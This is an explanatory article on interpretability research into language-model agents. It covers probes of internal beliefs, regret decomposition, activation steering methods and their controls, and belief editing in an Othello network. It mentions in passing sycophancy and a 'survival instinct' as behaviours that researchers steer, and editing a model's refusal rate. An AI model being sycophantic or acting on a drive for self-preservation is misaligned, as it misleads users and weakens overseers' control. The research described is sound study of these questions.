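# Can editing a language-model agent's internal representations make it act on what it represents?

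## The gap between what an agent represents and what it does

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model that chooses actions, plus a harness, which is the code that writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, performs the move or tool call and feeds the result back in. Such an agent can choose a bad action even when the model contains information that would have ruled it out. Researchers can often read this information from the model's internal numbers. Some have also changed those numbers, or the weights that produce them, to see whether the agent would then act on what it represents.

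In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, in a maze drawn in text characters. Each turn, the model received the whole 9×9 grid, including its walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. It wrote out some reasoning and answered LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. The researchers singled out three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. For each one, they gave the model the same grid again and asked whether the cell in that direction was a wall. The model correctly answered that it was all three times.

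Three cases are very few, and Okcu and colleagues took them from a set of 13 decisions chosen mostly for their failures. They also asked the question in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked, and not when it moved. Still, ignorance of the walls seems unlikely as a general explanation, because the model answered 93.9% of the wall questions correctly on 33 grid states that the researchers had collected for their failures. Finding out what information was available to the model when it chose a move requires looking inside it.

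### Reading a model's internal numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In these grid worlds, each cell is exactly one token. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called a hidden state, or activation. In gpt-oss-20b, a hidden state has 2,880 numbers. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the action comes from those probabilities. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

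A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's hidden states. Researchers record hidden states in many situations where they know the truth, then train the classifier on some of these and test it on the rest, leaving the model unchanged. Decoded belief is the information a probe recovers about the agent's situation. The term is operational and implies nothing about belief in the human sense.

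Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built the grid-world set-up that Okcu and colleagues later reused. Their probe took hidden states from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding. Repeating this for every cell gives a map. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly, while a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, classified 39.1% correctly. The maps placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true cells on average, even on 15×15 grids, but were inaccurate for walls.

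A decoded belief is better evidence of what the model has computed when the probe is linear, because a linear probe can compute little on its own. A larger probe may derive a fact that the model itself never computed, by combining traces of the prompt in the hidden state. With either probe, success shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

Probing a model's hidden states is not always more accurate than asking the model. Okcu and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 decision states, using questions about the cells next to the agent. The model's own answers were all correct, while the probe on hidden states from before the reasoning was correct between 73.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information.

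### Three sources of a bad action

An agent may go wrong because it represents the situation wrongly, because it favours the wrong outcome, or because its action follows from neither its beliefs nor its preferences, even though both are adequate. Okcu and colleagues organise their analysis around this division. The remedies differ. For example, an agent that represents the situation wrongly needs a more accurate representation, and making it act more faithfully on the one it has would not help.

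There is good evidence that wrong beliefs account for many of the agent's errors. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the decoded map at each step and compared them with the moves the agent made. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Some of these matches will be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid at least slightly better than the decoded one at every grid size, so the decoded map cannot be an exact copy of whatever the agent uses to choose its moves. Even so, many of the moves that look careless may be sensible given the agent's inaccurate map.

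A different experiment by the same group shows errors that come from wrong preferences, which a perfect map would not correct. The researchers removed the door from the grid and left the key, which now did nothing. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, against 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. The effect is modest, since the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door.

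The wall collisions seem to come from the remaining source, a failure to use what the agent represents. The agent gains nothing by walking into a wall, and the model can report the wall when prompted. But a single bad move is not enough to identify its cause. An agent that heads away from the goal may represent the goal in the wrong place, may prefer something else, or may have computed the right direction and output another. Separating these explanations requires estimating the agent's beliefs and preferences, then calculating how much the move loses when judged by both.

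### Splitting the regret

Okcu and colleagues make such a calculation. They get the belief from probes for the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, which together give a probability for each of the maze's 142 possible states. They get the preference from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers each state's value from observed choices, assuming that the agent more often chooses moves that lead to higher-valued states.

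Write v(s, a) for the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and E for the average over the decoded belief. For the emitted action a, the expected regret Δ is the average loss compared with an agent that knew the true state before it moved:

Δ = E[max over a′ of v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

This splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = (max over a′ of E[v(s, a′)]) − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[max over a′ of v(s, a′)] − (max over a′ of E[v(s, a′)])

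R, the belief-action gap, compares the agent's action with the best single action given the same uncertain belief. I, the value of perfect state information, is what the agent would gain from learning the true state before choosing. An agent that chooses the best action given its belief has an R of zero but may still have a large I.

Suppose the decoded belief gives probability 0.7 that the key is to the left and 0.3 that it is to the right. Going to the side with the key is worth 1, going to the other side is worth 0, and the agent goes right. The expected value is 0.7 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so R = 0.4. With perfect information the agent would always collect 1, but the best it could expect given its belief was 0.7, so I = 0.3. The total regret is 0.7. If the agent had gone left, R would have been 0 and the total regret 0.3, all of it due to uncertainty. R is computed from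 the belief rather than the outcome, so it stays at 0.4 even if the agent finds the key on the right.

Okcu and colleagues computed these quantities for 3,194 decisions in 200 runs, once for an answer the model was forced to give before reasoning and once for the action it output after reasoning. They also report results for the 762 decisions in states the probes had not seen in training. The last row of the table is entropy, which measures how spread out the decoded belief is.

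| Mean per decision | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The gap R falls by more than 40% with reasoning but stays well above zero. The decoded belief also becomes less accurate. On unseen states, the position probe's best guess is within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The researchers conclude that reasoning brings the action closer to the belief without improving the belief. The gap remains even when the decoded beliefs are correct. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, R fell from 0.514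 to 0.288.

These numbers depend on an inferred model of the agent's preferences, which predicts its actions poorly. On held-out states, this value model predicts 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. When the value model gets the agent's preferences wrong, R can be positive even for an action that best serves the agent's actual preferences. The method also infers these preferences from the same actions it then evaluates. If the agent ignored its information in some regular way, the fit would treat part of that habit as a preference, and R would be too small.

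The comparison before and after reasoning also uses different probes, different actions, and different value models with separately fitted scales. A flatter belief can lower R by itself. In the example with the key, a decoded belief of 0.55 instead of 0.7 cuts the gap for going right from 0.4 to 0.1, though the agent makes the same move. Since the decoded belief did spread out during reasoning, this effect may explain some of the fall in R. The direction of the result held when Okcu and colleagues varied how sharply the model of choice responds to differences in value, but that check covers only this one setting.

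In a control from the same work, the researchers used a related maze with four rooms and trained a classifier to predict moves from the agent's hidden states. When they replaced the agent's own moves with a route planner's moves as the labels, keeping the hidden states and training procedure the same, test accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The hidden states therefore support an almost perfect ranking of moves for this task, while the agent's behaviour is much harder to recover from them. A classifier trained on correct answers can use information that the model does not use, but this result makes it hard to argue that the agent plays badly because the relevant facts about the maze are absent.

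### Payoffs against a known opponent

When a game's payoffs are stated, researchers do not have to infer the agent's goal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, in repeated games where each player picks A or B. The prompt lists the points for each combination and all earlier rounds, and states that every player wants to maximise points. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the prompt does not give. A linear probe estimates this probability from the model's hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model names its action.

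From the estimate one can compute the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff:

best response = the action a with the largest sum, over the opponent's actions a′, of b(a′) × u(a, a′)

where b is the decoded belief and u the model's payoff. Say A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, and B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the probe puts the opponent's probability of A at 0.8, then A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 3.4, and the best response is A. A model that plays each action half the time expects 4.3, and so gives up 0.9 points per round.

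For all three models, best-responding to the belief decoded from the model's hidden state earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, with 1,000 games per comparison. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, Llama 3.1 70B's own play scored 0.344. The simple calculation of a best response to its decoded belief would raise that to about 0.98, which is 96.2% of the improvement over its own play that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed.

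The 95% should be read with care because it is based on the model's full set of action probabilities. Any probability on the weaker action counts against the model, so one that favours the better action nine times in ten still counts as beaten. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored each model on its single most likely action. Part of the loss comes from Llama's tendency to answer with the letter A. It often gives A a probability above 0.9 when A is the best response, but when B is the best response, B's probability is much lower and scattered. The preference stayed with the letter A when the order of the options was reversed.

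A probe that predicts the opponent's strategy from the model's hidden states may be computing the strategy itself from game information stored there. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training a control, a predictor of the same linear kind, on the raw game information (the payoffs, the moves of all earlier rounds and the round number) instead of the hidden states. If the control does as well as the probe, the probe's success shows little about any computation inside the model. The control stayed at chance on two harder quantities, the game's equilibrium strategies, which depend nonlinearly on the payoffs, and which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The probe did much better on both, so the model had evidently computed something about them. For the opponent's action probability, the control came close to the probe.

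The payoff analysis uses that last quantity, which is roughly a count of how often the opponent has played A, and anyone can take that count from the prompt. The payoff result therefore shows that the information was present in a simple form at the point where the model chose, but it does not prove that the model had formed an estimate and then disregarded it. Sobotka and colleagues answer this doubt in two ways. First, every later component of the network begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so it can use whatever a linear probe can read. Second, the same shortfall appears when they replace the decoded belief with the estimate the model gives in words. The second reply seems stronger because it needs no probe.

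Another result from the same study is evidence against the idea that a model must use the decoded belief to play well. The researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types and varied how hard it was to work out which. The probes recovered the type least accurately in the hardest version, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time in that version, more often than in the easiest one. It may have chosen its action directly from the history and the payoffs. When the researchers pushed hidden states along the probe's direction, play shifted in the repeated games, but only to a limited extent.

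The gap also depends on the model and the size of the game. Sobotka and colleagues could not access the hidden states of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in March 2026, so they compared its play with the best response to its stated beliefs. The best response did better than the model's own play in 8.5% of trials with two actions and in 28.1% with three. For this newer model, the gap has mostly disappeared in the simplest games, but some of it returns with a third action.

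### Knowing and doing in written reasoning

Before the probing work, evaluations of agents in games had already described a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can state what to do but does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap in Google's Gemma2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The task was a bandit problem, in which the player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A good player must sometimes press a button it knows little about. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound, encourages this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has tried less often.

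The model's written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases. In 64% of those cases, according to the paper's introduction, the model then took the greedy action, the one with the best record so far. The Decoder, a news site, reports 58%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Because of this greediness, the two larger models tried only about 65% of the buttons on average when given ten buttons and 50 turns. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

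It is less clear which source of error this belongs to, because two explanations predict the same button press in this task. The model had the right answer in its written reasoning and did not act on it, which looks like a failure to use information. But an agent that cared about the next reward and little about learning would also press the button with the best record. The written reasoning shows what the model can compute, but not what it is trying to achieve.

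On longer tasks, where an agent can lose money over many weeks, its results are usually compared with those of a policy that has access to the hidden facts. The gap between them, which is all of Δ in the regret formula, combines losses from not knowing those facts with losses from failing to act on what the agent knows. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a benchmark built around a reference policy that has only the information the agent has. The agent manages an electronics importer's orders for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change, including demand, the state of the port and the health of a supplier. It reads noisy weekly indicators and must write down its reasons with every order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

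The reference policy keeps a probability for each hidden condition and updates it every week by Bayes' rule from the agent's own stream of observations. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that comes out cheapest. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that always orders up to a fixed stock level and reads no indicators. The skill score places the agent between them:

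skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference cost $6,932, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Sonnet 5's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 scenarios each. Each model named 84% to 88% of the hidden disruptions in its written reasons, typically in the week the disruption began. Their skill scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that uses no information about the scenario, even though they named disruptions the fastest.

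Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy uses the true probabilities with which conditions begin, persist and end, while the models get only a description in words. A manager who writes "the port is congested" may also have little idea how long congestion lasts, and the right order size depends on that. Some of the shortfall that the benchmark counts as a failure to act on knowledge may therefore be a lack of knowledge.

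The benchmark also reports a "knowing-doing rate", which is how often stock still ran out in weeks when the model had correctly named the disruption. In scenarios with long disruptions, the rate was between 34% and 43%. It is a poor measure of the gap. Every model ran out of stock more often in disrupted weeks that it had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), presumably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. The two models with the lowest skill also had among the lowest rates, because they bought so much protection that they seldom ran out.

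Two runs show how different the failures are. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but ordered nothing, even though it had been out of stock for two weeks, because it was counting on 104 units in transit that the port was holding up. In the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units on top of the 117 already on the way, while selling about 20 a week.

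### What closing the gap would require

A general push towards action would have helped the first of those agents and made the second one worse. Any edit to a model's internals can likewise help in one case and do harm in another. In the example with the key, an edit that changes the action from "right" to "left" lowers R from 0.4 to 0. If the decoded belief instead favours the right by the same margin and the agent was already going there, the same edit still changes the action but raises R from 0 to 0.4. To close the gap, an edit has to move actions towards the best one under the belief and leave them unchanged when they are already the best.

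The decoded belief has to stay fixed during this measurement, because an edit that flattened it to even odds would bring R to zero and raise I to 0.5 without changing a single move. The strategic games allow a firmer test because their payoffs are given, so the edited model should earn more against the same opponent. In STOCKTAKE, it should spend less on the same sequence of disruptions.

Even if editing made an agent act perfectly on its decoded belief, the agent would still fail wherever that belief is wrong. By Arghal and colleagues' figures, more than half of the bad moves in their grid world were already the right moves according to the decoded map.

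## How internal representations are edited and how the edits are scored

To edit a hidden state, researchers run the model up to a chosen layer, change the vector there and let the remaining layers compute from the result, without changing the model's weights. Most edits use a direction v, a vector of length 1 with as many numbers as the hidden state h. Multiplying each number in v by the matching number in h and adding the products gives v·h, the coordinate of h along v, which measures how far h already lies in that direction.

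### The edits and their formulas

The simplest edit adds the direction to the hidden state, which researchers call steering:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses its direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced this method as activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). According to *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), they took the vector from the difference in activations between paired prompts, so they needed no labelled data or further optimisation.

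Addition gives every input the same push, so a state that was already far along v ends up farther still. Researchers can instead choose the final coordinate c and push each state by the amount it needs to get there:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, edit agents this way when the agents are about to ask a needless question.

Activation patching copies values from another run, the donor. A whole-state patch sets h′ = h_donor. A subspace patch copies only the coordinates along a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix V:

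h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_donor − h)

A whole-state patch copies over everything the donor run had computed at a site, so it can show that the site matters for the action, but not which information there matters.

Okcu and colleagues compared these edits in gpt-oss-20b's maze, using a window of up to 12 tokens at the end of the model's reasoning. Adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases. Patching a small subspace never produced the intended action, while patching the whole window produced the donor's action in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer.

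Erasing a direction sets its coordinate to zero:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If performance drops, the model probably depended on something along v. But zero is not always neutral. If hidden states normally have a coordinate of about 40 along v, erasing v by setting that coordinate to zero changes them a lot.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from only a few of them. Its encoder computes an activation z for each feature, and most of these activations are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

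Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer with such a feature by clamping it. They fix the activation of feature f at a chosen value a, decode, and add back the error e, the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild:

h′ = decoder(z with z_f = a) + e, where e = h − decoder(z)

Everything except the change in feature f cancels, leaving h′ = h + (a − z_f)w_f, where w_f is the feature's direction. Clamping therefore also adds a vector to h, and the size of that vector depends on how active the feature already was.

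If a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, −1), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then the coordinate of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The donor state, (−1, 2, 3), has a coordinate of 1 along v.

| Edit | New hidden state | New coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|
| Add v with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4, −1) | 5 |
| Set the coordinate to c = −1 | (0.2, −1.4, −1) | −1 |
| Patch the whole state | (−1, 2, 3) | 1 |
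| Patch only along v | (1.4, 0.2, −1) | 1 |
| Erase v | (0.8, −0.6, −1) | 0 |
| Clamp a feature with direction v from 0.5 to 4 | (4.1, 3.8, −1) | 5.5 |

Only the whole-state patch changes the last number, because the other edits move the state only along v, which has a zero there. Adding 3v to the donor state would bring its coordinate to 4, not 5, whereas setting the coordinate would make it −1 in both states.

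### Where the direction comes from

Researchers often compute the vector v as a difference of class means. They record hidden states from examples with and without some property, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used version of this method, uses matched pairs of examples, such as the same question followed by opposite answers. Researchers can also train a linear probe and use its weights as v, or optimise v directly until the model gives the desired text a high probability.

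These methods can produce different directions that classify equally well. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state, x and y, are both +1 when a door is open and −1 when it is shut. A probe that uses only x, a probe that uses only y, and the difference of means, which weights both equally, will all classify every case correctly. If the later layers use only y, steering along the first probe's direction will do nothing, while steering along the difference of means will have some effect.

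Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, compared probe weights with mean-difference vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states on medical questions. The two sorted reasoning failures into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% correct, against 33.3% by chance), but their cosine similarity was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The format of the training prompts also affects a vector's direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the others.

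In other tests the choice of direction makes a large difference. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. The detection task was to recognise texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering task was to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

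A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. For each editing method and concept, the researchers chose the edit strength that scored best on half of the instructions, then scored it on the other half.

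| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Probe weights and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. A badly chosen dose is unlikely to explain this gap, since each method had its own dose. Direct optimisation produced both the best and the worst vector in the table, so training a vector on the desired output does not guarantee that it will steer.

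### Layer, token, dose and gate

The best layer to edit has to be found separately for each model. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering worked best at 35% to 52% of the model's depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. The best layer also varied by behaviour in Llama 2, where it was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours.

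Researchers also choose which tokens to edit. Zavattari and colleagues edit only the last prompt token, where the model is about to ask or act, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features at every token. Editing a single token disturbs less of the computation, but the researcher has to know where the model makes its decision.

A dose of α = 5 may be large in one layer and negligible in another, because the size of the residual stream varies between layers. Liu therefore reports the dose as a percentage of the residual stream's size, which is about 17% at α = 1.5. Zavattari and colleagues derive their doses from examples. If the coordinate averages 10 when the model asks and 4 when it acts, the milder dose sets it to 4, and the stronger dose lowers it by another 6, to −2. An edit counts as a flip if it changes the chosen action, whether or not the new action is right. In Qwen2.5-3B, the milder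 dose flipped 20% of needless questions into actions, and the stronger dose flipped 97%.

Two edits of equal length can differ in strength because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measure an edit's strength by its effect on the output. They run each edit on neutral prompts and compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. They then scale every direction until this divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11.

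A gate determines whether the edit is applied to a given input. Zavattari and colleagues use a gate that allows the edit only when one probe classifies the request as unambiguous and another predicts that the model is about to ask a question. Without a gate, the edit would also be applied to agents that have good reason to ask. This would cause collateral damage, in which an edit turns correct decisions into wrong ones.

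### Controls

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answer, so a change in behaviour after an edit does not show that the chosen direction caused it. A random-direction control tests for this by repeating the edit at the same dose along a random direction. In the maze, a random vector of equal length produced the target action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as the direction that Okcu and colleagues had chosen for that action. The 3.6% is therefore not evidence of even a small effect specific to the chosen direction.

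A random-direction control works only if it moves the model's state as far as the edit being tested. Zavattari and colleagues ran theirs only at the milder dose, setting the random coordinate to its average in episodes where the model acted. Along a random direction, that average is nearly the same whether the model asks or acts, so the edit barely moves the state. They acknowledge that the control rules out a fault in the patching procedure, but not the possibility that an equally large random edit would also flip decisions. The 97% result in Qwen2.5-3B therefore has no random control of matching size.

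Random directions are also a weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the direction of interest and to most of what the model computes. Luo and colleagues steered the open model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Their vector raised the model's preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 on average. For 95% of 320 random directions, the effect was below 2.35. When they drew directions from the eight main axes along which hidden states vary, the 95th percentile rose to 3.84. Much of a vector's effect may therefore come from pushing along axes that the model uses heavily for many purposes.

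They also tried a stricter control that built new vectors from the same pairs of examples, choosing at random which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of 320 such vectors beat the original, so it narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance (p = 0.016 against 0.01). But all four were nearly the same vector as the original (cosine similarity above 0.80), so the failure provides little evidence about whether the original is specific to its concept.

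Reversing the vector's sign is a check that takes less work. If v represents a concept, subtracting it should push behaviour the opposite way, whereas an edit that only disrupts the model should do similar harm with either sign. In Qwen3-14B, the reversed vector changed the preference by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the effect of adding v. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) counts a vector as valid only if it moves the behaviour in the intended direction in at least one context and causes no significant shift the wrong way in any other.

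Applying the same edit at other layers tests whether its effect is specific to the chosen layer, which it isn't if the edit works equally well everywhere. In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit that worked well at layer 28 flipped 23% of needless questions at layer 24 and none at layers 12 and 20.

An edit may have no effect because the code is broken. A positive control checks for this by applying the same procedure to a behaviour that is known to respond. Liu tried 29 versions of steering to correct wrong medical answers, and none reliably did. The same code did change how often the model refused requests (p = 0.008), so the edits were reaching the model. To show that an edit could pass their full set of tests, Luo and colleagues steered from English to French, which passed in both models they tried.

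### How reliable steering is

In AxBench, prompting beat every edit, and larger doses of every edit made the models worse at following instructions. The low score for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to badly labeled features. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features by how well they matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the dose for each one. Their features scored close to AxBench's fine-tuning result, but below prompting. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts, and prompting also scored higher on these than on AxBench's. They describe feature steering as "controlled *damage*" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

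Later work has narrowed the gap with prompting in some settings. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains edits to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to hidden states. These edits beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, although on one the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A newer benchmark, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), covers personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about 3.0 at every level. Edits could match or beat it for the broadest behaviours but fell further behind as the requests became more specific.

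An edit that works in one model may also fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector and insert it into a run whose prompt has no examples. The researchers counted how often the model then reached at least 90% of its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors, which combine the outputs of selected attention heads, met this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations with default settings and 52% after a wide search over settings. Task vectors, which copy a whole hidden state, met it in 35%.

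These rates are optimistic because they are based on the best score over all the settings tried. Task vectors seemed to work better in larger models, and they worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The best layer again varied widely between models and tasks.

Averages over many inputs can also hide failures on individual ones. Braun and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They measured the model's preference as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores the model turns into probabilities. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure and defines steerability as the slope of this preference against dose. The preference can shift without changing the answer. For example,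 if the difference rises from −5 to −2, the same answer still has the higher logit.

Steering raised the average preference for the intended answer with all seven prompt formats, but lowered it on about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found that steering often has the opposite of the intended effect. The sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues tested had an average effect of 4.23, but at least seven of the 128 test items moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

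Braun and colleagues also found that vectors worked less well when the differences between paired examples pointed in scattered directions, and when the two classes overlapped along the vector. Researchers can check for both problems before steering.

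## Editing what the model represents about its situation

If an agent's action depends on its belief, researchers should be able to change the action by editing the belief. They would not need to know which action is right in each case, because the model would compute it from the new belief. This has worked almost perfectly in a small network that plays the board game Othello, but much less well in language models playing against an opponent.

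### Changing the board in an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, without the rules or a picture of the board. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

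A small neural network probe could read each square's state (empty, black or white) from the hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square, decided what it should contain instead, and adjusted the hidden state x until the probe reported the altered board B′. They did this by gradient descent, repeating the step

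x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's output and L measures how far that output is from B′. The researchers made the edit at the most recent move's token, starting at a chosen layer and repeating it in every later one. After an edit in a single layer, later layers would still take in information about the old board from the unedited tokens. Even with repeated edits, each new layer partly restored the old board before the next edit.

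In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation of the board. They relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate. They could then edit the board with ordinary steering instead of gradient descent, by adding the probe's direction for the desired label in every layer.

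They scored the edits on 1,000 positions. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Without an edit, there were 2.72 errors on average. Gradient descent reduced this to 0.12 and steering to 0.10. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at least 95% of the positions had no errors. Erasing a disc reduced the average further, to 0.02. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could have produced.

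Othello is a favourable case for belief editing. The legal moves follow from the board and the player to move, and the network learned to compute them from 20 million games. It has no goals to weigh or payoffs to compare. Before any editing, it nearly always predicted a legal move, so it had almost no belief-action gap. A language-model agent has to combine its belief with a goal described in the prompt, using a network that learned mostly from other kinds of text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, so the representation is not unique to one network. But these models had also been trained to predict Othello moves.

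The Othello network does not always seem to need the whole board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has simpler rules for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the represented board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network still used this representation, even if it also had simpler rules.

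### Steering beliefs about an opponent

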